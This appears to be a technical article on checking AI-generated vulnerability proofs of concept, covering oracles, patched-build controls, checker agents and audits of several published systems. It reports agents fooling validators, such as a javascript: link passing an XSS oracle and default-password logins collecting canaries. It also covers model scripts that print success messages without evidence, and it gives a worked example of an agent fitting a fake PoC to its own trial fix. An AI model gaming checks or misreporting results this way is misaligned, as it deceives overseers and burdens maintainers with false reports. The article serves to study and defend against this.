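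The researchers then selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure to the developers. They have received 12 CVE numbers so far, including some for flaws that let attackers run code in vLLM and in other software for training or serving language models. But they don't say how they chose the 100 findings or how many proved to be real bugs. The other 88 did not necessarily fail, since disclosure was still under way. The figure of 510 is the number of proofs that the oracles accepted, and nobody has published an error rate for them.

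### Letting a model write the checks

Some bugs involve neither a crash nor a secret. Chen and colleagues give the example of a smart contract whose `mint` function lets anyone become the owner of any token, even one that somebody else already owns. The contract runs normally and the attacker might not make money, but the token has a new owner. To detect the bug, a validator has to specifically check who owns the token.

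Their system, SmartPoC, has a model decide where to look. It gives the model the bug description, the PoC and a list of the contract's public functions and variables. The model picks a value to watch and an action to perform, then adds code that records the value before and after the attack. For a flaw that lets an attacker take over a contract's administrator role, the added check amounts to this:

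```
before = admin(contract)
run the attack
after = admin(contract)
confirm if before != attacker and after == attacker
```

The system runs the test and compares the recorded values. If they differ, it asks a model whether the change is evidence of the reported bug, and it confirms the bug only if the answer is yes. Chen and colleagues stress that the decision rests on runtime evidence rather than a model's opinion, but this is only partly true, because one model call chooses what to measure and another interprets the result. Still, requiring a changed value leaves a model much less room to make things up than letting it simply declare the bug real.

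Two security experts judged 98.3% (117 of 119) and 98.6% (365 of 370) of SmartPoC's confirmations on two benchmarks to be correct. But every contract in both benchmarks was labeled "vulnerable", so accepting every PoC that ran, without comparing values, would already have given 87.6% and 93.4%. The repaired contracts described earlier are a better test of the comparison. There, SmartPoC wrongly confirmed one bug in 139 contracts and one in another 100 when it used DeepSeek-R1.

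But the precision was much lower on raw findings from six static analysis tools. Experts checked random samples of the findings that SmartPoC had confirmed, and only 75% to 80% were correct, depending on the dataset. One tool writes very short descriptions, and 14 of the 20 wrong confirmations of its findings came from the model misreading the description. Checks that a model derives from a report generally have this weakness. If the report is vague, the model has to guess which change would prove the bug, and almost any attack changes something.

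The comparison also doesn't show whether the PoC had powers a real attacker would lack. Some functions accept calls only from the contract's owner. Chen and colleagues write that a PoC for such a function needs to impersonate the owner or set the ownership accordingly, which their test framework allows. This may be reasonable when preparing for an attack by someone else. But if the attack itself depends on the owner's powers, the recorded values will show a real change that no outsider could cause.

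Nor can Chen and colleagues entirely rule out, as they acknowledge, that a PoC passes by altering the target's behaviour.

### Who checks the oracle

An oracle is also a program, and agents are good at finding bugs in it. Dolan-Gavitt describes three times a model fooled XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting. The validator opened a link in a browser and looked for a pop-up message on the target's site. In one version, the developers forgot to check the link's type, so the agent submitted `javascript:alert("XSS")`, which makes the browser show the message without any help from the site. In another, they had switched off the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's pages. A third accepted the text `666` in the browser's console as evidence. A fixed value like that is much weaker evidence than a random one, because it might appear there for some other reason.

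Challenges with secrets are harder to cheat, but their set-up can still be flawed. XBOW had to change the default passwords in its test targets because agents were otherwise collecting canaries by logging in as the administrator. Antiproof's test for code execution may have a similar gap. The script that writes $s$ also contains $s$, so an attacker who could read and write files might copy the secret into place without running anything. Shakevsky and colleagues restrict access to the challenge files and review every environment by hand, which may prevent this.

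The denial-of-service test seems the weakest of the six because it involves no secret. A script that floods a small test server with ordinary requests could make it fail its health check, and the oracle as described would accept that failure as proof of a bug. The researchers don't say how many of their 510 proofs were of this kind.

Someone also has to write each oracle. Shakevsky and colleagues test six capabilities instead of dozens of bug types, so people can review a small number of oracles and reuse them. But bugs outside those six may need a new oracle from an expert, and the system doesn't yet handle cross-site scripting, because the attacker may control the code in the browser. In *CVE-Genie*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) instead have agents write a new verifier for each exploit. Their system reproduced 428 of 841 published vulnerabilities, across 141 types of weakness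 and 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability attempted. This covers far more than a few fixed oracles could, but each of the 428 verifiers could contain a different mistake. The next section gives error rates for oracles that come with PoCs.

A canary can also confirm behaviour that the developers intended. Dolan-Gavitt mentions web interfaces for home storage devices, many of which are designed to let users read any file on the device.

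Logic bugs are the hardest to cover, and they are common. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of real-world smart contract vulnerabilities are logic bugs. If a bug reveals private information, people can plant a secret by hand, for example in another user's profile or on an admin page. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access controls in Redmine, a project-management system.

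When a bug lets an attacker change data rather than read it, the validator can sometimes choose a random value and require the PoC to make the target store it. This might work for the missing privilege check in Caliptra's firmware, if the command that lacks the check changes a setting.

Suppose a web shop accepts the same discount code twice. The price is public, the order is valid and there is nothing to steal or plant as proof. An oracle could compare the two totals, but it would need to know that each code should work only once. If the shop's developers meant the codes to be reusable, the oracle would confirm a bug that doesn't exist.

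## Comparing with a patched build and a harmless input

A sanitizer report or a returned secret is hard to fake, but something other than the reported bug may have caused it. A validator can check for this by changing one thing and rerunning the test. In a *patched-build test*, it runs the same PoC on a version of the target where the developers have fixed the bug. In a *benign-input control*, it runs the vulnerable version with a harmless input. The signal should be absent both times.

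### What the two controls show

The 64-byte buffer needs a small change here, because nobody can patch a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose an older release of `packet.c` lacked the length check on line 8, so a 100-byte packet really did overflow `buf`, and the developers fixed this by adding the check. A valid PoC for the old release gives these results:

| | 100-byte packet | 10-byte packet |
|---|---|---|
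| Old release | Sanitizer report | Normal reply |
| Release with the check | Packet rejected | Normal reply |

If the 100-byte packet causes a sanitizer report on the fixed release too, that report isn't evidence of the bug that the check fixed. If the harmless 10-byte packet causes a report on the old release, the report doesn't depend on the attack. Sending the harmless packet to the fixed release tests whether that build works, because a server that fails to start would also produce no sanitizer report.

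The two controls catch different mistakes. A script that prints `[VULN]` whatever happens fails both. A harness that calls `copy_name` directly with 100 bytes passes the harmless-input control, since 10 bytes fit into the buffer, but it fails the patched-build control because it bypasses the new check in `read_packet`. A script that reads the target's version number and reports success for every release before the fix passes the patched-build control, but it fails the harmless-input control because it ignores the input.

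The result of a patched-build test also depends on where the developers put the fix. If they had added the check inside `copy_name`, the direct call would pass both controls. Passing them therefore doesn't show that an attacker can reach the function, which needs a separate check.

A signal that persists on the patched build may still come from a real bug. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues count a PoC only if it causes a sanitizer crash before the patch and none after it. Their agents, tasked with reproducing known bugs, also produced 759 PoCs that crashed the patched versions. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest versions, and the researchers traced those crashes to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also found 18 cases where the official patch hadn't fully fixed the original bug. A validator is right not to count such a PoC as proof of the reported bug, but someone should review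 any genuine sanitizer report before discarding it.

The comparison is most informative when the two builds differ only in the fix. Wang and colleagues searched the project history for the first commit on which the known PoC stopped working, and the median patch in their collection changes seven lines. A validator would learn much less from comparing releases a year apart, because a rewritten parser might reject the PoC for reasons unrelated to the bug.

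How the signal disappears on the patched build also matters. *SEC-bench Pro* has separate labels for a patched build that returns a controlled error, one that shows no effect and one that runs out of time. A PoC passes only if the patch blocks it in every run, and a timeout doesn't count as blocked. Intermittent crashes need extra care because a bug that crashes the target in one run out of five has an 11% chance of causing no crash in ten runs, even without a patch.

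### An audit of 102 published cases

The most detailed test of both controls used the output of a system built to reproduce published vulnerabilities, described in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025). A language model, mainly GPT-4o, reads a CVE entry and writes a single script that sets up the vulnerable software in Docker containers, runs an exploit and prints a message such as `VULNERABILITY_TRIGGERED`. Its developers reported success for 71 of 102 CVEs. They told the model to include explicit checks for success, but they acknowledge that it can still "simulate" success and that a person may have to review the code.

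In August 2026, Bo Chen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences audited all 102 cases for *From Runnable to Verifiable*. Before running anything, Bo Chen wrote down what each vulnerability should do, based on its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The audit then graded the evidence by four conditions:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| G1 | The run produces a candidate signal, such as a crash or a success message |
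| G2 | The signal matches the behaviour expected from that CVE |
| G3a | The signal is absent on benign input |
| G3b | The signal is absent on the patched build |

A case that meets G2, G3a and G3b gets the top grade, E1. E2 requires only G2 and G3a, for cases without a patched build, and E3 means that the evidence is incomplete. (The paper calls a signal that passes G3a "input-independent", which is the reverse of what the test requires.)

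After a pilot with 20 cases, Bo Chen ran the remaining 82 and repeated five from the pilot, for a total of 87 runs. Of these, 34 produced a candidate signal, and 23 of those signals matched the expected behaviour. The patched-build test gave a verdict on 30 cases, including four from the pilot that are not among the 34. The signal was still present in the patched build in 20 of the 30 cases.

The benign-input control ran on 19 cases, and in seven the signal also appeared on harmless input. Three of the 19 had no verdict, two because there was no meaningful harmless input and one because the program wouldn't build. Of the 16 cases with a verdict, seven failed the control.

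The paper lists the outcome of each case, so we can see how often the controls agreed. Fourteen cases have a verdict from both:

| | Absent on benign input | Present on benign input |
|---|---|---|
| **Absent on patched build** | 4 | 2 |
| **Present on patched build** | 3 | 5 |

A validator that used only the patched-build test would have accepted two cases that fail the harmless-input test. Using only the harmless-input test, it would have accepted three that fail the patched-build test. The numbers are small, but running both tests seems worthwhile.

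Four cases passed both controls, but two of them didn't match the expected behaviour, so two passed every test. One is a flaw in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from HTML. The other is a cross-site scripting flaw in the web framework Beego. Beego 2.3.5 returns the attacker's script unchanged, while 2.3.6 encodes it as harmless text.

Most cases never received both controls, so it would be misleading to say that only two of the 102 reproductions were genuine. Seven more of the 34 matched the expected behaviour and failed neither control, but for each, at least one control was missing or inconclusive.

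### How much the success message was worth

Bo Chen also tested whether the model's own scripts could tell real reproductions from false ones. A script counts as positive if it printed its success message. Chen judged the scripts against the patched-build test, which counts a case as real if its signal disappeared on the patched build. All 30 cases had already produced some signal, which could be the success message or a crash that the script didn't recognise.

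| | Signal absent on patched build | Signal present on patched build |
|---|---|---|
| **Script printed its success message** | 6 (true positives) | 11 (false positives) |
| **Script did not print it** | 4 (false negatives) | 9 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of genuine cases in which the message appeared, specificity is the share of the others in which it didn't, and precision is the share of messages that were right:

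$$
\text{sensitivity} = \frac{6}{6+4} = 60\%, \quad
\text{specificity} = \frac{9}{9+11} = 45\%, \quad
\text{precision} = \frac{6}{6+11} \approx 35\%
$$

The precision is barely above the base rate. By this measure, 10 of the 30 cases (33%) were genuine. The share was 35% among cases with the message and 31% (4 of 13) among those without it, so reading the message gave almost no information about whether a case was genuine. The sample is small, with 95% confidence intervals of 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity.

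CVE-2020-1967 shows how a convincing crash can fail the patched-build test. The flaw lets an attacker crash a program that uses OpenSSL by sending a malformed extension while setting up an encrypted connection. The model's PoC instead calls the OpenSSL function `SSL_check_chain` directly and passes `None`, Python's null value, where the function needs a connection. A comment in the PoC reads "simulate vulnerability". The program crashes with a segmentation fault, as the CVE entry would suggest. But OpenSSL 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix, crashes in the same way, because the function was never meant to accept a null argument.

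A benign-input control might well have missed this, since a valid connection wouldn't cause the crash.

CVE-2021-31162 is a bug in Rust's standard library that frees the same memory twice if a panic (Rust's way of stopping on an error) occurs at the wrong moment. A PoC therefore has to cause a panic on purpose, then show the memory error that follows. The test script counted the panic itself as success, so it reported the bug on both the vulnerable and the fixed version.

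The script for CVE-2025-0182 fails in a simpler way. The reported flaw lets an attacker exhaust the resources of Danswer, an AI assistant, but the script prints its success message without checking whether this happened. A run with a harmless request should reveal the problem, but the audit tried neither a harmless request nor a patched build on this case. Lotfi and colleagues appear to have checked the outcome by hand, so the attack may have worked, but the success message is not evidence that it did.

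The scripts also missed genuine signals. In some cases, the target crashed with a floating-point exception while the script printed that it had not triggered the bug. Bo Chen's best-known example is Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that lets attackers run code. The script reported failure because it looked for a marker file that the exploit never created, although according to the audit the attack had executed. This example is less convincing than the crashes because the evidence quoted for it is that the web request finished normally and returned "Hello, world!", which a demonstration server might well send in reply to any request. Comparing the response with the response to a harmless request would have shown whether it was evidence of the attack.

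Some of the 20 failures on patched builds may be errors in the audit. For flaws in system libraries, Bo Chen tried to install the fix by upgrading Linux packages, but some of the old Linux versions no longer received updates, so no fix was available. The paper counts these cases among the 20 and doesn't report how many there were. A valid PoC would still work on such a "patched" image. Three cases fit this pattern: they matched the expected behaviour and passed the benign-input control, but still produced their signal on the patched build. One of them concerns Expat, a C library for reading XML, which is the sort of software Linux distributions supply as a package.

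The PoC may also have tested a different bug from the one on its label. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained a CVE number different from its folder's name. The script in a folder for one TensorFlow vulnerability ran the trigger for another. If the "patched" build fixes only the labeled bug, the signal can persist because the other bug is still there.

Lotfi and colleagues ran into the opposite problem with sudo, a tool that lets Linux users run commands as an administrator. Debian 11's copy of sudo looked vulnerable from its version number, but Debian had already added the fix to that older version. The exploit worked only after the researchers built the original release themselves. So a validator shouldn't rely on version numbers to decide which build is patched. If a known valid PoC exists, running it on both builds is a better test. Wang and colleagues did this for every bug in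 CyberGym.

Bo Chen calls all these results exploratory, since they come from one author and one collection of scripts, and the planned statistical tests need cases from several papers. The exact rates could be quite different for another system, particularly one with a newer model. The individual examples depend much less on the sample, because a null argument that crashes the fixed version is a false confirmation however common such cases are. The audit is also too harsh on Lotfi and colleagues. Its claim that they never checked for the specific effects of each CVE rests on a mostly empty column labelled "Postcond.", but that column records only the manual checks they made when automated ones were impossible or had failed.

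### When nobody has fixed the bug yet

An agent that finds a new bug has no patched build to compare with. The validator can still use a harmless input, preferably one that differs from the PoC only in the feature that the report blames. An empty packet might make the program return before it reaches any relevant code, so nearly every PoC would pass the control. For the old release without the length check, the validator could send 64 bytes and then 65, with otherwise identical content. The validator should choose the pair itself, because an agent that supplies its own control can pick one that is certain to produce no signal.

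The validator can also create a patched build with a *trial fix*, a small change to the target that tests the report's explanation. If the report blames a missing check in `copy_name`, the trial fix adds one:

```c
if (len > sizeof buf) return;
```

If the patched build still crashes, the explanation is wrong. This test would expose the faulty harness with the 10-byte array, because the new check still allows a `len` of 64 and the sanitizer report stays the same.

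*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses trial fixes in its search for new vulnerabilities. An agent writes and applies a small patch, after which the PoC must stop working. The agent then removes the patch, and the PoC must work again. Without this second step, a patch that broke the build would look like a successful fix.

All 23 patches in Wu and colleagues' trial passed, but this is weak evidence for the method. The agent transcribed the results itself, and the researchers did not re-run the tests. Two of the three targets were exercises, and the third, OpenAI's Python library, accounted for 11 of the 23 findings. A table elsewhere in the paper lists no working PoC for that library. The two figures may come from different runs, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. They present this part of the work as a prototype and claim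 only that the patches block the demonstrated behaviour.

### How an agent could game its own fix

An agent that writes both the PoC and the trial fix can make them fit each other. Take the current `packet.c`, which has the length check and no overflow. The agent submits a PoC that reads a packet from a file and ends like this:

```c
read_packet(data, len);
if (len > 64)
    puts("[VULN] buffer overflow in copy_name confirmed");
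```

Its trial fix changes one line of `read_packet`:

```c
if (len > 64) exit(1);      /* previously: return -1 */
```

The controls then give these results:

| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| 100 bytes, original target | `[VULN]` message |
| 10 bytes, original target | No message |
| 100 bytes, with the trial fix | No message, because the program exits before `puts` |
| 100 bytes, trial fix removed | `[VULN]` message |

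This is exactly the pattern of a real bug, and the fix looks like a sensible precaution, but nothing overflowed. The controls show what a signal depends on, but they can't make a signal reliable if the PoC can produce it by itself. A validator that required a sanitizer report would reject this PoC on the first run.

An honest agent can get the same pattern, with genuine sanitizer output, for a false bug report if its harness calls `copy_name` directly with 100 bytes and its trial fix adds the check shown earlier.

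Models often write fixes that stop a PoC without repairing the program properly. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes agents that bypass the crashing code, disable the feature or handle the PoC's input as a special case. Le, Shi and Xing gave models 112 real bugs from 84 projects. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC in 90.2% of cases, but 32.7% of those patches failed tests that the project's developers had written for their own fix.

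That failure rate probably overstates the problem for confirming bugs, because a trial fix doesn't have to be good enough to ship. For example, PHP's function `range`, which builds a list of values, crashes on `range(9.9, [])` because it treats an argument of the wrong type as text. The developers corrected the condition that sorts arguments by type. Another possible patch raises an error just before the faulty access unless both arguments are text. This patch fails the developers' test because it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. It would still work as a trial fix, since it shows that the wrong type causes the crash.

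A fix that only blocks one particular input doesn't show this. The models in this comparison weren't given the PoC, so they had little opportunity to write such a fix, but an agent that wrote the PoC itself knows exactly which input to block. All 112 bugs were real, so the study couldn't measure how often agents invent a fix for a bug that doesn't exist.

Someone else, either a person or a separate agent, should write the trial fix from the report without seeing the PoC. The validator should build and run both versions itself. It can then vary the attack, for example with packets of 65, 100 and 5,000 bytes, to see whether the fix blocks more than one input. *P2Patch* (2026) uses a similar idea for known bugs. It holds back a set of PoCs that work on the vulnerable version and fail on the officially patched one, and runs them only after the system has finished its own patch. A patch that blocks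 only the PoC it was built around fails this test. A new bug has no official patch to show that the extra PoCs concern the same flaw, so the validator has to judge this from the crashes.

The fix must also leave normal use intact, which is particularly important for bugs that don't crash anything. Suppose a web shop lets one customer read another's invoices. A trial fix that blocks all invoices would stop the PoC, but it would give little evidence about who should have access. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable control, in which a user who should have access makes the same kind of request before and after the fix and must succeed both times.

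If the maintainers later fix the bug, the validator can run the saved PoC on the commits just before and after their change. This test is usually better evidence than a trial fix, because the agent couldn't have written its PoC to fit a patch that didn't exist. It comes too late to spare the maintainers a false report, but over many reports it would measure the pipeline's error rate.

Even then, a fix doesn't prove the report was right. A maintainer who receives the false report about `copy_name` might add a length check there as a precaution. The harness that calls the function directly would then crash the build from before the change but not the one from after it.

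## Having a second model re-run and review the proof

Clean runs, strong signals and control runs all depend on rules written before the PoC arrives. For many bugs, nobody can write such rules in advance, so some pipelines leave the final decision to a second model, which reads the PoC and in some designs also runs it.

### When a fixed program cannot decide

One difficulty is that PoCs come in many formats. Zhao and colleagues point out that a browser bug may need a script that controls several processes through the developer tools, while a compiler bug may need one file in the compiler's internal language. A validator written for one of these can't run the other or detect whether it succeeded.

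Logic bugs are harder still. In LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, their system found a mistake in the instruction definitions for NVIDIA chips. When a program converts a one-bit signed integer to a certain floating-point format, the result has the wrong sign, but nothing crashes. A validator could easily print the number, but it would need LLVM's rules to determine which sign is correct.

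Vacuous assertions need a reader too. Only someone who compares `assert(read_packet(data, 100) == -1)` with the bug report will notice that it proves nothing.

Sometimes running the code can't settle whether a reported bug is real. One report about Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, said that a call copied zero bytes from a null pointer and that Rust treats this as undefined behaviour. The call existed, but an agent in Zhao and colleagues' system rejected the report after checking two versions of Rust's documentation and finding that the rule had changed between them. Copying zero bytes would normally have no visible effect under either rule.

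### A checker that repeats the run

Zhao and colleagues' system, ANYPoC, divides the work among three agents. An *analyzer* reads the code and rejects reports it finds to be wrong. A *generator* tries to write a PoC for each remaining report and may give up. A *checker* then decides whether to accept the PoC.

The checker receives the bug report, the PoC files and the logs that the generator saved, but it can't see the generator's conversation. This should keep the generator's reasoning from influencing the verdict. The checker works in three steps:

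1. It states which signal would show the bug, such as a sanitizer report or a difference between two runs.
2. It copies the PoC into a fresh workspace, runs it there and saves the new output.
3. It looks for the expected signal in the new output. If the generator's logs disagree with this output, its instructions are to go by its own run.

In one case, the reported bug was that the target cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits, which could cause an overflow. The checker decided that a valid PoC should trigger a report from an undefined-behaviour sanitizer. It ran the PoC with several settings, got no such report, and rejected the PoC.

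The checker must also judge whether a real user or attacker could trigger the bug through normal operation, because some false confirmations reproduce. In the 64-byte buffer example, the checker can expose an invented sanitizer report by running the PoC. But the stand-alone imitation overflows in any workspace, and so does the harness that calls `copy_name` directly with 100 bytes, so the checker can reject those two only by reading their code.

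Anyone who copies this design should also give the checker a fresh build of the target. Zhao and colleagues write of a "fresh environment" and a "fresh workspace" but don't say whether that includes the target. If the checker reused a build in which the generator had deleted the length check, it would see the same overflow as the generator.

### Results on the 192 reports

Zhao and colleagues ran ANYPoC on the same set of reports, half true and half false, that they gave to the unaided agents. One variant used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 for every role, and the other used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex.

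| | Claude variant | Codex variant |
|---|---|---|
| False reports rejected (of 96) | 82 | 92 |
| False reports accepted | 14 | 4 |
| True reports with a valid PoC (of 96) | 62 | 61 |
| True reports with an invalid PoC | 6 | 2 |
| True reports given up | 28 | 33 |

A proof of concept (PoC) from ANYPoC is real evidence that a bug report is true. The Claude variant returned PoCs for 68 true reports and 14 false ones, a ratio of about 4.9. The ratio was about 16 for the Codex variant and barely above 1 for the unaided agents.

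Even with its stricter process, and despite giving up on about three in ten true reports, the system produced more valid PoCs than the unaided agents, which produced 43 and 47.

ANYPoC did worse on true reports written by people than on those written by a model. Its two variants gave up on 19 and 21 of the 48 human-written reports, compared with 9 and 12 of the 48 model-written ones. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the gap. Reports from a public bug tracker may more often need a particular machine or configuration, which would make them harder to reproduce in a container.

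Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Zhao and colleagues took the 48 model-written false reports from those ANYPoC had rejected during their bug-finding campaign. When they tested the system on those reports again, the Claude variant accepted 6 and the Codex variant accepted 3. The campaign used a mix of models, so this isn't an exact repeat, but it suggests that a false report rejected once could be accepted on another run.

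Some outside evidence about PoC quality comes from the developers of the tested programs, who have adopted 46 of the campaign's PoCs as regression tests to make sure that fixed bugs don't come back. They classed two other reports as intended behaviour. A checker can miss such cases because confirming that a program behaves as described doesn't show what its developers intended.

### Why the last stage's share looks small

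In the paper's ablation study, the analyzer agent made 71.8% of the rejections of false reports, the generator agent 20.7% and the checker agent 7.5%. The checker's small share doesn't by itself show that the pipeline hardly needs one.

But the checker can reject only what reaches it. The percentages match 125, 36 and 13 of the 174 rejections that the two variants made in total. On that reading, the variants handled 192 false reports between them (96 each), and 31 got as far as the checker:

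| Stage | False reports that reached it | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | 192 | 125 | 65% |
| Generator | 67 | 36 | 54% |
| Checker | 31 | 13 | 42% |

The checker stopped 42% of the false PoCs that reached it. If the other stages had behaved the same without it, the variants would have accepted 31 false reports instead of 18. The reports that reach the checker are probably the hardest ones, because two agents have already failed to reject them.

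Each stage's share of the rejections depends heavily on what the earlier stages do. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different sample of 96 false reports, the analyzer made only 14.3% of the Claude variant's rejections, the generator 67.9% and the checker 17.8%. A better way to measure a stage's value is to remove it and count the additional false confirmations in the final output.

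Still, 18 of the 31 false PoCs got past the checker, so a second model's approval is far from proof.

### What these rates mean for 1,000 reports

Half of the reports in the test were true, compared with about 4% of those the bug-reporting agent produced in the campaign. At that rate, about 40 of every 1,000 reports a pipeline receives would be true.

Let $\pi$ be the share of reports that are true. Of the true reports, a share $v$ get a valid PoC and a share $w$ an invalid one. Of the false reports, a share $f$ get a PoC that the pipeline accepts. Then the share of accepted PoCs that are valid is

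$$
\frac{\pi v}{\pi (v + w) + (1-\pi) f}.
$$

For the Claude variant, $v = 62/96$, $w = 6/96$ and $f = 14/96$. The 40 true reports yield about 26 valid PoCs and 2 or 3 invalid ones, and the 960 false reports yield another 140 invalid PoCs.

| | Valid PoCs | Accepted PoCs | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided Claude Code | 18 | 959 | 2% |
| ANYPoC, Claude variant | 26 | 168 | 15% |
| ANYPoC, Codex variant | 25 | 66 | 38% |

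(The earlier estimate of one valid PoC in 46 for unaided Claude Code used only the model-written reports, so it differs slightly from the 2% here.)

The Claude variant rejected 85% of the false reports in the test, yet about five of every six PoCs it accepts in this example are worthless. False reports are so common that wrongly accepting even a small share of them produces more worthless PoCs than valid ones. For half of the accepted PoCs to be valid, $f$ would have to be about 2.5%, or one false report wrongly accepted in every 40.

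The checking still saves reviewers a lot of time. If a person needs half an hour to assess each PoC, the unaided agent's 959 PoCs would take about 480 hours to review, compared with 84 hours for the Claude variant's and 33 for the Codex variant's.

The Codex figure is quite uncertain because it depends on four mistakes in 96 false reports. Given random variation alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 10%, which would put the share of valid PoCs anywhere from roughly 60% down to 20%.

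The model-written false reports also favour ANYPoC, because it had already rejected all of them. In real use, $f$ may therefore be higher and both variants may do worse than in the table. The 48 human-written false reports don't have this bias. The Claude variant accepted 8 of them and the Codex variant only 1, but reports people file in a bug tracker may not resemble those from a bug-hunting agent.

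Zhao and colleagues don't say how many accepted PoCs were rejected by the three researchers who triaged the campaign's reports. That count could have answered the question directly.

### A review that can leave a finding open

In MJOLNIR, MacDonald and colleagues' firmware auditing system, a second agent also reviews each PoC but doesn't run anything. It receives the finding, the first agent's explanation, the changes to the worktree, and the last test command with its exit code and output. It can also search and read the source code. The output comes from a real run, but in the first agent's own worktree, so the reviewer can't tell whether the PoC would succeed in a clean one.

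This final review covers much of what the automatic diff check misses. The reviewing agent has instructions to reject PoCs that replace the target's logic or make only vacuous assertions.

Rejecting a PoC and rejecting a finding are separate decisions in MJOLNIR:

| What happened | Status of the finding |
|---|---|
| The PoC passes the diff check and the final review | Open, with a verified PoC |
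| The reviewer rejects the PoC | Open, unverified |
| The test set-up can't exercise the flaw | Open, unverified |
| The attempt reveals a guard that blocks the attack | Closed |

An honest attempt on the 64-byte buffer ends in the last row. The agent sends 100 bytes, `read_packet` returns -1, and the reviewer can point to the length check on line 8. Similarly, while trying to write a PoC for a finding in the firmware for Caliptra's control unit, an agent found a guard that an earlier review had missed, and the final review closed the finding.

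Some real flaws will always remain "unverified" in this system. Security chips need protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power or clock so that it skips an instruction. Firmware might lack a required second check that guards against this. But MJOLNIR's firmware tests run on an ordinary computer, where nobody can disturb the chip, so no PoC can demonstrate the effect of the missing check.

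ANYPoC has no such category and discards the report when its generator gives up. In the example with 1,000 reports, this would lose 12 to 14 of the 40 true bugs.

Relabeling the discarded reports "unverified" would rescue few of those bugs unless the pipeline also recorded why each report has no PoC. The two variants would reject about 830 and 930 reports, of which roughly one in 70 would be true, and hardly anyone would read through them. With the reasons recorded, a person could skip the reports for which an agent found a specific guard and look at those that failed because the container lacked the necessary hardware.

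### Real bugs that the reviewer dismissed

MJOLNIR's reviewing agent also checks each finding before anyone has tried to write a PoC, and this initial review closes far more findings than the final one. Its instructions require it to assume that a function is safe if it can't find the definition, and to call a finding exploitable only after building a step-by-step argument from the source.

To measure how many real bugs this scepticism rejects, MacDonald and colleagues scanned a release of Caliptra's core firmware containing 34 security bugs that its developers later fixed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the auditing agents found 18 of them, but the reviews dismissed 8 of those as false or not exploitable. Seven of the 8 were dismissed in the initial review, so no agent attempted a PoC for them.

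The other model in this test, Gemini 4 Argon, dismissed only 2 of the 19 known bugs that its auditors found. Both bugs left secrets in memory after use, and the reviewer dismissed them because the firmware gives an attacker no separate way to read that memory.

These counts are rough, because each model scanned the firmware only once and a program matched findings to known bugs by file, line numbers and keywords. Whether a dismissal was wrong also depends partly on what counts as a vulnerability. Three of the 8 bugs that Flash's reviews dismissed were missing hardening measures, which an attacker may not be able to exploit on their own. Human experts disagree about such cases too. Maintainers agreed only 51% of the time on 56 findings from other Caliptra scans that more than one of them labelled, largely because one maintainer gave more weight to whether the flaw was exploitable by itself.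 The other five dismissals are harder to defend, because maintainers had fixed four of those bugs as security problems and the fifth, which the final review dismissed, has a CVE number.

Models given the same instructions can review findings very differently. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, Gemini 3.8 Flash closed 71% of the findings that reached the initial review, Gemini 4 Argon closed 47%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 closed 97%. Sonnet left only three findings open over three runs, and maintainers confirmed all three, but a reviewer that closes nearly everything can achieve perfect precision fairly easily. The 24 findings Flash left open were also all real, but it dismissed 8 of 18 known bugs in the other test.

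A pipeline can reduce wrong dismissals by limiting which findings a reviewer may dismiss from reading alone. It could require the reviewer to name the file and line of the guard that blocks the attack, and send the finding on for a PoC attempt if the reviewer can't. It could also send on a random sample of dismissed findings to keep a running estimate of how many real bugs the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

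### A judge that reads only the test and the log

*Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well a model judges PoCs. The paper's system, PoVSmith, tests Java applications that use a library with a known vulnerability. An agent (GPT-5.2-Codex) writes a test meant to show that an attacker can exploit the library's flaw through the application. A script builds and runs the test, and another model, GPT-5.1, reads the test and the log and judges whether the test triggered the vulnerability.

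The system produced 152 tests. Two researchers independently inspected each one, sometimes stepping through the program in a debugger, and brought in a third when they disagreed. They found that 84 tests demonstrated the vulnerability and 68 did not.

| | Test was good | Test was bad |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 accepted it** | 69 | 34 |
| **GPT-5.1 did not accept it** | 15 | 34 |

(The bottom row includes 14 tests for which the model answered "unknown". Most of those didn't compile.)

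GPT-5.1 judged 103 of the 152 tests correctly, or 68%. Accepting every test would have been right 55% of the time. Kanchi and colleagues note that the model's rejections were slightly more reliable than its acceptances (69% against 67%), but it also accepted half of the bad tests, which matters more for a confirmation pipeline.

The model also had to state its confidence, and it answered "high" every time, so a pipeline couldn't use these answers to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check.

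The agent that wrote the tests also judged them, and was right 62% of the time. Kanchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 did somewhat better because it read logs from an actual run, whereas the agent may have relied on output it had made up. This is plausible because in nine cases the agent believed that a test had compiled when it had not. But GPT-5.1 judged only nine more of the 152 tests correctly, and it was also a different model from the one that wrote them.

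One of the bad tests produced a misleading log. It concerned a flaw in the library Fastjson that can let attackers run code. The test passed a suitable input to the application and checked that the result was empty. It then compared the library's version number with 1.2.83 and, since the version was older, threw an exception with the message "Vulnerable fastjson version detected". That message appears in the log from the real run, but the test never checked whether an attacker could run code.

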